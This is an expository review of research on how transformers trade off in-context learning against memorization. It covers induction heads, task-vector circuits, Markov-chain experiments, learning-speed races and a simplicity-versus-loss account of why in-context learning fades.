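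Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets after a set number of steps and continued training normally. With this "temporary forgetting", networks recalled common words from their weights and used the context for rare or unseen ones. This worked even when word frequencies were so skewed that ordinarily trained networks could not handle rare words at all. However, the number of steps with resets has to be right. When the resets ended too soon, the structural ability survived only some of the time, and the researchers searched for the best settings by trial and error.

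They also adapted the method to GPT-2, a language model that had already been trained. During 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, they replaced about a tenth of the embeddings in every batch with random ones, then restored the originals afterwards. The model became much better at completing simple syllogisms about a word it had never seen, while the same amount of ordinary training hardly helped.

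### Separate paths for context and query

Another remedy changes the network itself. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the two kinds of learning conflict because a transformer uses a single vector for the query to represent both which character the image shows and what the context indicates about its label.

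They examined these vectors in trained transformers. In models that recalled labels well, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each character. In models that learned in context, the vectors for a single character split according to its label in the context. Few models showed both patterns clearly. Using a more powerful image encoder with the same transformer also eliminated in-context learning. The researchers think that once an image's vector contains enough information to solve the task, the network tends not to use the context.

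Their network, CoQE, separates the two kinds of information. An image encoder processes each image separately, including the query. A transformer then takes only the context as input and produces a vector for each character in it. For characters not in the context, the network has a stored vector. It scores each possible label by taking the dot product of the query's vector and the label's vector.

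The table shows the percent accuracy of CoQE and a standard transformer of about the same size (1.0 and 0.9 million weights) after 100,000 training steps. Guessing would give 50% on the in-context test.

| Training data | Transformer, in context | Transformer, in weights | CoQE, in context | CoQE, in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% bursty, Zipf exponent 0 | 73.1 | 4.1 | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| 90% bursty, Zipf exponent 1 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 90.3 | 82.0 |
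| 90% bursty, Zipf exponent 2 | 49.7 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| 50% bursty, Zipf exponent 0 | 64.5 | 17.8 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| 10% bursty, Zipf exponent 0 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 |

CoQE did better than the standard transformer on both tests in every condition except the most skewed one, where its recall was somewhat lower. When embeddings from newer Llama models replaced the images, the standard transformer's in-context accuracy stayed at chance, while CoQE's reached 65% to 80%.

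The separate paths are not enough by themselves. In an early version, the vectors that the transformer computed from the context became more and more like the stored ones, and in-context learning faded as usual. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the scores during training and increasing it over time. CoQE scored 55% in context and 99.6% in weights without the noise, and 91% and 89% with the best amount of it. Adding noise to a standard transformer did not help, so the result depends on combining the noise with the separate paths.

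L2 regularization and a form of temporary forgetting did much worse than CoQE in the same experiments. In-context accuracy averaged 63% with regularization and 50.5% with forgetting across the five conditions. But the comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related experiment with GPT-2, that regularization may need around ten million steps to take effect and that forgetting was meant for unfamiliar embeddings, which these tests don't include.

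The runs were also too short to show whether CoQE's in-context learning lasts. Its accuracy dipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered, which is encouraging. But the networks that Singh and colleagues trained were still getting better at in-context learning after 500,000 steps, five times the length of these runs, and lost the ability only later. CoQE also requires a clear division between the context and the query, which many ordinary language tasks don't have.

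## Which circuits carry out the two solutions?

In the classification experiments of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a small network switched from in-context learning to a rival strategy through changes to its first layer alone. Researchers can explain transformers trained on Markov chains more fully, because the data are simple enough to write down each strategy's exact predictions and then trace how the network computes them.

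### Four ways to forecast a symbol

Suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, and the pool contains two chains. The table also shows a new chain from outside the pool.

| Chain | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Share of A in a long sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored chain 1 | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Stored chain 2 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| New chain | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The new chain produces the sequence AABAABAABA, and the transformer must predict the next symbol. The current symbol is A, so the correct probability of another A is 50%.

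A generalizing strategy uses only the context. The crude version ignores the order of the symbols and gives A a probability equal to its share of the context, seven out of ten, or 70%. The full version counts pairs of consecutive symbols. A has followed A three times, and B has followed A three times. Adding one imaginary case of each, as the newcomer did with the urns, gives A a probability of 4 out of 8, or 50%.

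A memorizing strategy, as in regression, weights the stored chains by how well they fit the context. If Tᵢ(a → b) is the probability that b follows a in chain i, the forecast for the next symbol b is

Σᵢ pᵢTᵢ(current symbol → b)

Here too there are two versions, which calculate the weights pᵢ differently. The crude one compares the counts of each symbol in the context with each chain's long-run shares. Seven As and three Bs favor chain 1 by 69% to 31%, so the forecast for A is 61%. The full version multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in the context. The context contains AA, AB and BA three times each, which is eight times as probable under chain 2 as under chain 1, so this version favors chain 2 and its forecast for A is 27%.

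| | From single symbols | From pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 61% | 27% |
| Generalizing | 70% | 50% |

In this setting, f_mem corresponds to memorizing from pairs and f_gen to generalizing from pairs. Park and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer can use any of the four strategies, depending on the number of chains and the amount of training.

Two tests identified the strategies. The first shuffles the context, which leaves the share of each symbol unchanged but destroys the pairs, so only the strategies that use pairs should get worse. In the second, the model sees a context from a new chain, and the experimenter reconstructs the transition table implied by the model's predictions. The experimenter then finds the table's closest match among the training chains and among an equal number of newly drawn chains. The table should be about equally close to both sets if the model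 generalizes, and closer to the training chains if it memorizes.

These tests divided the models into four groups, and the forecasts in each group closely matched the expected strategy. Where a model was changing strategies, a weighted mixture of the four strategies fit its forecasts almost perfectly. Park and colleagues estimated the weights only from sequences that pool chains had generated, yet the weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training. When they added four arbitrary strategies to the mixture, the added strategies got weights near zero. The models did slightly better on new chains than the mixture predicted, perhaps because models rely on memory more when a sequence is familiar.

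Another test used the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which a randomly drawn chain would almost never produce. While the model was generalizing from pairs, it continued the pattern without error. After more training, when it was memorizing from pairs, it followed the stored chain whose transitions were most similar to the sequence's and got only a third of the symbols right.

As with the urns, a longer context makes such mistakes worse. *A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* explains that with few chains, f_mem retrieves the one most compatible with the context. But even the closest stored chain may be a poor match for a new one. Park and colleagues calculated that with 10 symbols, the closest stored chain is typically further from a new chain than the average of all the stored chains. As the context grows, f_mem moves from something like this average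 to a single chain.

### The order in which they appear

The models started by generalizing from single symbols whatever the size of the pool, and then took different paths:

| Chains in the pool | First | Next | By the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Generalizing from single symbols | Memorizing from single symbols | Memorizing from pairs |
| 64 | Generalizing from single symbols | Generalizing from pairs | Memorizing from pairs |
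| 2,048 | Generalizing from single symbols | Generalizing from pairs | No further change |

With 64 chains, the model switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs after about 600 steps. Memorizing gradually took over, starting after about 1,000 steps. The runs lasted about 108,000 steps, so a model with 2,048 chains might still change with longer training.

Gibson and colleagues saw the same three paths in runs of up to a million steps. In their transformer, the middle path starts at about 94 chains, and they estimate that it ends at around 7,000.

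Transformers probably use single symbols first because they are easier to count. A network can count single symbols by averaging the whole context in one operation, but to count pairs it must first bring neighboring symbols together. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the input so that every item represented the latest pair of symbols. Pairs were then as easy to count as single symbols, and the stage of memorizing from single symbols disappeared. The order also depends on how the network represents positions. A model trained on 128 chains that had to learn its own representation of positions memorized from single symbols for a long time before it used pairs.

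### Tracing the connections

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each strategy. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention operation and one multi-layer perceptron, and represented each position with a vector of 64 numbers. The chains had 10 symbols, and the sequences were up to 256 symbols long.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the vector at its position, and later components read the sum. One can therefore draw the network as a diagram in which each connection carries one component's output to a later component. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded what passed along every connection. They then ran it again, replacing the vectors on one connection with their average over all the sequences, which removed any information specific to the current sequence. If the forecasts changed a lot, they must have depended on that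 information.

After testing every connection this way, the researchers kept the important ones and disabled all the others at once. They also added and removed single connections to see whether any was missing or unnecessary.

The circuits for single symbols are simple. When the network generalizes, its first attention layer averages all the symbols in the context, and its first perceptron turns the average into a forecast. The current symbol has almost no influence on the forecast. When the network memorizes, it computes the same average, and its two perceptrons combine the average with the current symbol to produce the forecast of a stored chain.

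### The induction head

To generalize from pairs, the transformer uses an induction head. This is a pair of attention operations that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and copies what followed them. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes the version that transformers develop on Markov chains, which calculates probabilities from the pairs in the context. For the sequence AABAABAABA, it works as follows:

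1. At each position, the first attention layer looks up the previous symbol and adds it to the vector, separately from the position's own symbol. The vector at the third position now represents "B, preceded by A".
2. The second attention layer takes the current symbol, A, and compares it with the "preceded by" part of every vector. It finds a match at positions 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9.
3. The same layer copies the symbols at these positions, which are A, B, A, B, A and B, and averages them. The result is half A and half B.
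4. The last perceptron turns these shares into probabilities.

No step requires a stored chain, so the circuit works equally well on chains from the pool and on new ones.

The traced circuit differs slightly from this standard description because the first perceptron processes each pair before the pair reaches the second attention layer. An induction head could work without this step.

An induction head needs two layers because the second searches for information that the first has added. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer transformer could do the same only with exponentially longer vectors. It also shows that two layers are enough when the next symbol depends on several earlier ones. An earlier passage may then match the current one only partly, but attention still gives it some weight. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the result is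 a smoothed statistical estimate, not merely a copy.

### Encode, average, decode

The circuit for memorizing from pairs begins in the same way, with the first attention layer adding the previous symbol at each position. But the second attention layer then spreads its attention over the whole context instead of searching for matches. Gibson and colleagues summarize the circuit in two equations:

φ = (1/C) Σⱼ λ(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

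forecast = ψ(x_C, φ)

Here C is the number of pairs in the context, and x_C is the current symbol. The first perceptron, λ, encodes each pair as a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors. The average, φ, is a task vector, an internal summary of the context that later layers use to identify the task. The second perceptron, ψ, uses the task vector and the current symbol to produce the corresponding row of the stored chain's table.

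In the example with two stored chains, a single number per pair would be enough. A suitable code is the logarithm of how much more probable the pair is under chain 1 than under chain 2:

| Pair | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +1.39 | −1.39 | −0.69 | +1.10 |

In the sequence AABAABAABA, the codes for AA and AB cancel out, and the three BAs pull the average over all nine pairs down to −0.23. The negative sign means chain 2 is more likely. Multiplying the average by nine and undoing the logarithm gives the earlier odds of eight to one. The decoder then only has to look up what follows A in chain 2. A trained network develops its own code, with many numbers per pair, but works on the same principle.

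The code must treat each pair as a unit. If it added a number for the first symbol to a number for the second, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs, so ABABABAB and AAAABBBB would have almost the same average. Attention can only add up such separate contributions, so this circuit needs a perceptron before the averaging step.

### Evidence for the task vector

Gibson and colleagues disabled every connection outside the circuit in a model trained on 32 chains, and the forecasts changed little. With 64 or 128 chains, the circuit alone was not enough, and they had to restore many more connections. The two equations are therefore a simplification for larger pools.

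A second experiment tested the central claim more directly and also worked for the larger pools. The researchers ran a model trained on 128 chains on a sequence from one chain and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran the model on a sequence from a different chain and inserted the saved output. The model now applied the first chain to the current symbol of the second sequence. If the second sequence ended in 7, for example, the model forecast what usually follows 7 in the first chain. So the network takes the identity of the chain from the task vector and the current symbol from elsewhere, as the second equation describes.

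The same kind of swap works for memorizing from single symbols, except that there the task vector comes from the first attention layer.

Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the task vector contains about which chain produced the sequence. The estimate rose during training towards log₂ M bits, enough to identify one of M equally likely chains. The calculation assumes the task vectors for each chain follow a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers left out the model with 64 chains because its estimate fell late in training, probably due to a flaw in the method.

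The transition tables themselves should be in the second perceptron. Park and colleagues looked for them there by converting each neuron's output into a forecast and comparing these forecasts with rows of the tables. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.34 for an untrained network.

| Chains in the pool | Mismatch with rows from the pool | Mismatch with rows from new chains |
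|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With four chains, individual neurons clearly match the stored rows. With 64 chains, the difference is small, even though that model also ended up memorizing. Park and colleagues found that reconstructing a row took more neurons as the pool of chains grew, so the network may spread each row over many neurons.

They also observed the circuit change during training, in a model with 64 chains and one attention operation per layer. After 189 steps, both layers attended to most of the context. After 855 steps, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in an induction head. By the end, the second layer again attended to the whole context, while the first still attended to neighboring symbols. The two circuits for pairs thus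 share much of their first layer, but the competing strategies in the classification experiments shared the second.

### Why the induction head forms abruptly

While a transformer generalizes from single symbols, its loss barely moves. When the induction head forms, the loss drops suddenly. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until only a few numbers mattered, and assumed an unlimited supply of chains. Two of these numbers describe the induction head:

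- δ measures how strongly the first layer prefers the previous symbol.
- β measures how strongly the second layer prefers positions where the information from the first layer matches the current symbol.

Both start at zero, so attention is uniform and the network can only average the context.

An induction head might seem hard to learn from scratch, because the first layer's picking out of previous symbols and the second layer's matching appear to be useful only together. If so, the benefit would depend on the product βδ. When both numbers are zero, a small change in either one alone would not affect the loss. It would also be unclear whether to increase or decrease them, since the product is positive when both have the same sign.

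A more careful calculation shows that the loss near the starting point is approximately

L₁ − aβ(1 + δ) − bδ

where L₁ is the loss of generalizing from single symbols, and a and b are small positive constants. The product is still there, but β and δ now each lower the loss on their own. These effects come from two small statistical biases in the data.

The bias that favors δ comes from chains returning to a recent symbol. In a random chain with 10 symbols, the probability of returning to the same symbol after two steps averages 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The symbol before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next symbol than one picked at random from the context. This favors attention to the previous symbol in the first layer, even though the finished induction head doesn't use this guess.

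The bias toward β exists even while the first layer still averages everything up to each position. Suppose that B often follows A. The symbol just before a B is then more likely to be A, so A is slightly overrepresented in the average at B's position. If the current symbol is A, matching it with these averages slightly favors the positions with B, and B is a good forecast of the next symbol. The effect at the i-th position is proportional to 1/i, because the previous symbol is one of about i in the average. The sum of these effects over the context is proportional to log C, so *a* is proportional to (log C)/C, while *b* is proportional to 1/C.

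Under this steady push, β and δ grow slowly and the loss hardly changes at first, but then it drops suddenly. One reason is that attention exponentiates its scores, so equal increases in a score have larger and larger effects. With 256 symbols in the context, raising δ from 0 to 2 increases the previous symbol's share of attention from 0.4% to only 2.8%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the share from 18% to 61%. The other reason is that β and δ reinforce each other through their product.

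Gibson and colleagues tested two of the theory's predictions. When they removed the first bias by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of every sequence at random, δ grew with the square of the number of training steps instead of in proportion to it, as predicted, because β had to grow first. The theory also predicts that the induction head takes longer to form with longer contexts, in proportion to C/log C. This held for the simplified network and for a transformer with ordinary learned weights, as long as the researchers used a basic optimizer and a simple method of representing positions.

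With AdamW, the optimizer used to train the traced transformer, the formation time hardly depended on the context length when the network learned from every position in a sequence. The prediction failed altogether with rotary embeddings, which the traced transformer used to represent positions. So the theory convincingly explains why the change is abrupt and why it leads to an induction head, but it can't predict when the change happens in the original network.

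### One circuit, two solutions

A network can generalize without an induction head, because the task-vector circuit can both memorize and generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a small network that could only encode pairs, average the codes and decode the result, so it couldn't form an induction head. It memorized the chains when the pool had few of them, and it came close to f_gen on new chains when the pool was very large and the task vector had at least about 100 numbers.

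The number 100 comes from the 10 × 10 possible pairs of symbols. A task vector of that length has room for the frequency of every pair, so the decoder can calculate the forecast from the context alone. But with a small pool, even networks with long enough task vectors memorized the chains.

The full transformer also developed all four strategies without an induction head once the vectors had about 100 numbers. The researchers ruled out an induction head by forcing the second attention layer to average the whole context. The vectors in the main experiments had only 64 numbers, which may be why generalizing from pairs required an induction head there.

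Finding a task vector therefore doesn't show which solution a network has learned. That requires testing the network on new chains or finding out what the vector represents. Gibson and colleagues took the second approach with their memorizing transformers, training linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the pair frequencies from the task vector. For comparison, they built some vectors to identify the chain and others to hold pair frequencies. When the pool was small enough for the vector's length, the chain's identity could be decoded better from the transformers' task vectors than from the vectors built to hold pair frequencies. The pair frequencies could never be decoded better from the transformers' task vectors than from the vectors built to identify the chain.

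## What sets the threshold, the speed of learning or the size of the network?

A network trained on many tasks may learn the general solution because it has no room to store them all. The threshold would then be the number of tasks that fills the network. Alternatively, the network may have enough room, but storing many tasks takes so long that the general circuit forms first. In that case, anything that changes how fast one circuit forms relative to the other should move the threshold.

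The regression experiments don't show whether the speed of learning or the size of the network sets the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold for the larger transformer, as we would expect if storage were the limit, but a larger network may also memorize faster. Separating the two explanations requires changing the speed of learning without changing what the network can store.

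### Two answers added together

Nguyen and Reddy trained a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a perceptron on a classification problem in which the context always contains a copy of the query. The transformer memorized labels when the pool of item-label pairs was far smaller than about 10,000, and copied them from the context when the pool was far larger.

To explain the switch, they built a simpler model in which the two solutions work independently. The perceptron sees only the query and produces a score from memory. Attention produces a second score by copying a label from the context. The model adds the scores, and the total z gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two numbers describe the attention part:

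- β measures how strongly attention prefers items that match the query. The copy's share of attention is e^β/(e^β + C − 1). With C = 100, this is 1% at β = 0 and 50% at β = 4.6.
- v measures how heavily the copied label counts in the score.

Early in training, these numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = (q/C)(e^β − kv) and dβ/dt = (q/C)ve^β

Here t is training time, q is the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label, and k is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by C makes the growth slow at first, but it becomes abrupt because each increase in β speeds up the next.

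Both rates are proportional to q, which starts at 1/2 and falls as the perceptron memorizes. The more labels the perceptron memorizes, the less error remains for attention to correct. If the perceptron memorizes them all before β starts growing quickly, copying never develops. Until the copying circuit forms, it hardly affects the loss, so it doesn't slow down memorizing.

According to the model, copying emerges once the accumulated error, 2∫q dt, reaches about

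√(2π) × C × e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the starting value of β. A perceptron without enough room for M labels would go on making errors forever, so the accumulated error would always reach this level in the end. A perceptron with enough room makes only a limited amount of error before it has memorized everything. Copying then emerges only if that total is large enough, which makes the outcome a race.

### Evidence for a race

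Nguyen and Reddy tested which case applied by training the perceptron alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs. Its error always fell fast enough to keep the total finite, even with about five times as many pairs as at the threshold. So a lack of capacity did not cause the network's switch to copying.

The total error grew in proportion to M^0.7, an exponent they measured and did not derive. Setting the total equal to the amount that copying requires gives a threshold proportional to

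C^(1/0.7) ≈ C^1.43

Doubling the context length should raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, because copying takes longer to learn when attention has more items to search. When the original transformer was trained with different context lengths, the threshold grew as the context length to the power 1.41, which is also a factor of about 2.7 per doubling. A storage limit would not explain this increase, since a longer context doesn't change how many labels the perceptron can hold.

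The balance of labels in the context also affected the threshold. Normally, chance gives each context slightly more of one label than the other. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query, which is a copy of a random item, has a 55% chance of being labeled +1. This small advantage makes v positive before attention can find the match, much as small statistical biases start the growth of an induction head on Markov chains. Nguyen and Reddy removed this advantage by putting exactly 50 of each label in every context. The threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to copy, even though the number of labels to store was the same.

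The model also explains why the random seed matters near the threshold. The accumulated error required for copying to emerge depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in the starting weights cause large differences in when it emerges. Accumulated error rises steeply early in training and then levels off. A network with a favorable start reaches the required amount during the steep part, and one with a slightly worse start never does. Only a narrow range of starting values would make copying emerge late. This split appeared in about 250 runs with 9,666 pairs, where copying either emerged early or did not emerge at all in some 450,000 steps.

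All this assumes that the two scores add up, which Nguyen and Reddy tested separately. If they do, the loss after copying has emerged should be about e⁻ᵛ on new items with a match in the context. Without a match, attention picks an arbitrary item, whose label is wrong half the time, so the loss should be about v/2. A loss of 0.001 with a match therefore implies a loss of about 3.5 without one. The transformer's losses followed this relation closely, which is good evidence that the two circuits are largely independent in this network.

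The evidence comes only from a problem where memorizing uses only the query and copying uses only the context, and Nguyen and Reddy say that storage limits may matter in other problems. They also point out that the total error can be infinite for a reason unrelated to storage. If item frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of at most 1, rare items dominate the loss and the network doesn't memorize them, so there is always error left to push the network toward copying.

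### The race on Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues saw three training paths on Markov chains, separated by two thresholds in the number of chains. The induction head forms only above about 94 chains, and above an estimated 7,000 the network never goes on to memorize the chains.

The lower threshold can't be a storage limit. With 128 chains, the network first generalizes and later memorizes the chains, so it has enough capacity to store them.

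Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between the induction head and the circuit that memorizes from single symbols. If the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two circuits' forecasts, training shifts weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better. Training also improves a circuit more slowly when it has little weight, because it then has little effect on the forecast. An early lead can therefore determine which circuit the network ends up relying on, even if the other would eventually have been better. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to learn for any number of chains above the threshold.

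They tested this with two interventions, each with four random seeds:

| Intervention | How it works | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the induction head | Training adjusts the first layer's attention to the previous symbol at a tenth of the usual rate | About twice as high |
| Speeding up memorizing | The second perceptron receives a signal that identifies the chain | About ten times as high |

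Separate checks showed that each intervention affected mainly the circuit it was meant for. Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test, because it leaves the network's structure and storage capacity unchanged. These networks also trained ten times as long, to make up for the slower learning. The identifying signal has a larger effect but is harder to interpret, because the network no longer has to recognize the chain, which may also free some of its capacity.

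As in classification, the outcome near the threshold depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with the same architecture and loss function on the same 94 chains. The induction head formed early in some networks and had still not formed in the others after 50,000 steps.

### The limit near 7,000 chains

The upper threshold is harder to measure, because a network that has not memorized yet might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues therefore measured the delay between the formation of the induction head and the moment when the training loss fell below that of f_gen, which is impossible without some memorizing. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains, roughly in proportion to

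1/(7,000 − M)²

By this formula, the delay is 16 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,000, and infinite at 7,000. (The fit also includes an offset.) The estimate is extrapolated from the median of four seeds at each pool size. A delay that grew very fast but stayed finite could look similar over the range tested.

A second estimate used the share of chains that a network memorizes. The researchers counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 below that of f_gen. They chose this margin because networks trained on unlimited chains show differences of about that size by chance. The share began to fall at around 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the decline continued in a straight line. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but this one is also an extrapolation, both in the number of chains and in the length of training.

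A transformer of fixed size can't memorize every chain if there are enough of them. The tables of 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free probabilities, while the transformer has about 91,000 weights. But a network can get a lower loss than f_gen by storing just some of the chains, so we can't tell from this rough count when memorizing stops altogether.

To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues used the small network that can only encode pairs of symbols, average the codes and decode the result. They measured how many chains it could be trained on before it lost its advantage over f_gen on the training data. Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference to this number, while removing one from the decoder lowered it about tenfold, from thousands to hundreds. Lengthening the task vector raised it roughly exponentially, up to about 100 entries. They conclude that it is relatively easy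 to identify the chain, but harder to represent many chains in a short vector and turn that vector into the right probabilities.

This supports a storage limit, though learning speed may also matter. The runs lasted 400,000 steps, and a network with a deeper decoder may do better partly because it learns faster. The small network also had a deeper decoder than the full transformer, so its limits don't apply directly to the full transformer.

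### What would happen if training never ended?

The explanations differ most in what they predict for very long training. If only learning speed matters, a network that learns a general solution first may later memorize the tasks instead, however many there are. If the network's storage capacity also matters, the general solution should last when the number of tasks is above some threshold.

In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, the general solution fades only if something weakens it. Once copying works, memorizing slows down by a factor of about e⁻ᵛ but doesn't stop. Without a penalty on large weights, v keeps growing and the network goes on copying. With a penalty of strength λ on v, it settles where

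ve^v = r/λ

Here r measures how far the perceptron is from having memorized the labels. It starts at about 1 and falls towards zero. With λ = 0.001, v is 5.2 when r is 1, and the copied label alone gives the correct label for a new item a probability of 99.5%. When r has fallen to 0.001, v is 0.57 and the probability is 64%.

In the full transformer, copying faded when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the perceptron. This doesn't explain every case of fading. In the character experiments of Singh and colleagues, a penalty on all the weights slowed the fading. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that such a penalty affects both circuits in larger networks, which makes the net result hard to predict.

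For regression, Raventós and colleagues reported that above their threshold, more training moved the models only closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues present their own results as a refutation. Their models kept drifting towards f_mem throughout training, even with many tasks. The claims come from different settings and lengths of training:

| Source | Setting | Longest training | Conclusion for large pools |
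|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, pools of up to about a million tasks | 1 million steps (standard model), 2 million (small model) | Models move towards f_gen |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, regression and classification, pools of up to 4,096 tasks | 100,000 steps, but 2 million with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 | Models drift towards f_mem |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, limit inferred from smaller pools | About 1 million steps | Above about 7,000 chains, f_gen lasts |

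Much of the conflict between the regression results comes from how the two groups measured distance. Raventós and colleagues measured how far a model's predictions were from ridge regression's. Wurgaft and colleagues used their relative score, which is 0 at f_gen and 1 at f_mem. Suppose the two predictors are 0.10 apart in mean squared difference. Early in training, a model is 0.030 from f_gen and 0.110 from f_mem. Later, these distances are 0.020 and 0.080. The model is now closer to both predictors, but its score has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 because it has lost errors that neither predictor makes while also moving towards f_mem.

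Both observations can therefore be true of the same model. The absolute distance shows that the model is still getting better at new tasks. The score may be an early sign that this improvement will end, since a model that keeps moving towards f_mem must eventually move away from f_gen. Wurgaft and colleagues saw that reversal with 64 regression tasks and think it is likely with all the pools they tested, given enough training.

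Their regression results don't directly test the earlier claim, however. They discuss examples with 256 and 512 tasks, whereas the small model of Raventós and colleagues had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Below that threshold, Raventós and colleagues also found that models eventually turn towards dMMSE. The thresholds of different networks aren't strictly comparable, and the noise variance in the later study was an eighth as large. But the later study's 100,000-step runs contained 12.8 million sequences, a tenth of the number in the earlier standard runs, so they are weak evidence of what happens after very long training. Raventós and colleagues also made a weaker claim than the one the later study disputes, since they acknowledged that their runs were finite.

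The longer urn runs are stronger evidence that the general solution can fade late in training. With 256 and 512 urns, the models eventually moved from f_gen to f_mem, though later than Wurgaft and colleagues had predicted. They did not run any larger pool for this long.

The result also depended on how the size of the weight updates changed during training. With a constant size, some models seemed to stop partway between the two predictors. Gradually reducing the size brought them closer to f_mem, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, the reduction helped when the updates had grown to full size over the first 500 steps of training, but not when that had taken 5,000 steps. So a model that drifts towards f_mem may never reach it. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that the time the general solution takes to fade could approach infinity when the pool is so large that the two predictors hardly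 differ.

Gibson and colleagues also expect the general solution to last when the pool of tasks is large, but they attribute this to the network's inability to store and decode that many tasks. They acknowledge that the training loss was still falling slowly in their runs, so a network trained on more tasks than the estimated limit might eventually memorize them.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) emphasizes the amount of data instead, in a theory of text generated from topics. The tasks are M hidden topics, and specializing means learning the word probabilities of each one. This takes a number of training words proportional to M times the size of the vocabulary, and the trained transformers followed this rule. Above a threshold in M, the in-context solution comes first and lasts for a period that grows with M, then gives way to the specialized one. The rule doesn't include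 the size of the network, so it implies that the in-context solution would give way at any M, given enough text. In a network of fixed size, this can happen only if the network has room for the topics.

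## Does a preference for simple solutions explain the results?

A transformer trained on a finite pool of tasks would get its lowest loss from f_mem, yet in many runs it comes close to f_gen first. One explanation is that the general circuit forms faster. Other explanations are based on the two predictors rather than on circuits. f_mem fits the training data better, but f_gen is simpler.

Carroll and colleagues point out that neither advantage is enough by itself. A preference for simplicity explains why a network generalizes at first but not why it later stops, while a lower loss explains only why it ends up memorizing. Together they can explain both stages if simplicity counts for more early in training and loss counts for more later.

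### The cost of a list

The urn game shows why the balance would shift. Suppose the regular and the newcomer each have to send someone a record of the draws in as few bits as possible. With an efficient code, a sequence to which the sender assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Nine reds and one blue in a given order would take the regular 6.2 bits and the newcomer 6.8.

The regular saves about half a bit per sequence, but the receiver needs the list of house urns to decode the message. If the list takes 30 bits to send, the newcomer's method uses fewer bits in total for up to about 55 such sequences.

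A house with more urns needs a longer list. The list also saves less on each sequence, because a long list of random urns comes closer to the newcomer's assumption that every mixture is equally likely. For both reasons, it takes more sequences for the total savings to exceed the length of the list.

### A formula for the balance

Wurgaft and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for trained transformers. They borrow from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behavior as the best possible adaptation to a problem under given constraints. Their imaginary learner has to decide between two hypotheses, f_mem and f_gen, and its prediction is an average of theirs:

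p × f_mem + (1 − p) × f_gen

The weight p is the learner's posterior probability for f_mem. It depends on how well each predictor explains the training data and how plausible each was before training.

Let ΔL be the average loss of f_gen on the training tasks minus that of f_mem. If the loss is a negative log-probability, each training observation adds ΔL on average to the log-odds in favor of f_mem, so an ideal learner would accumulate NΔL after N observations. Neural networks use their data less efficiently. Their loss typically falls as a power law, and after N observations it is about A/N^α above its final value, where A and α are constants. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess over N steps and divide the total by what an ideal learner would gain from one observation. This gives an effective number of observations, γN^(1−α), where γ is another constant.

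For the prior, they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor. Each predictor gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exponent β allows for the fact that a transformer isn't an ordinary computer, so a long program may be less of a burden for it than the number of bits suggests. The log-odds of f_mem are then

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

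Here ΔK^β means ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β). The loss term grows with training, while ΔK^β is fixed. With a small pool, f_mem has a large loss advantage and little to store, so it is favored almost immediately. As the pool grows, K_mem increases while K_gen stays the same, and ΔL shrinks because the two predictors become more alike.

### When does the general solution fade?

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time to transience, N\*, when the learner gives both predictors equal weight:

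N\* = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so the exponent is 2. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Penalty ΔK^β | Loss advantage ΔL | Time to transience | Weight of f_mem after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 10,000 steps | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 40,000 steps | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 160,000 steps | 1.5% |

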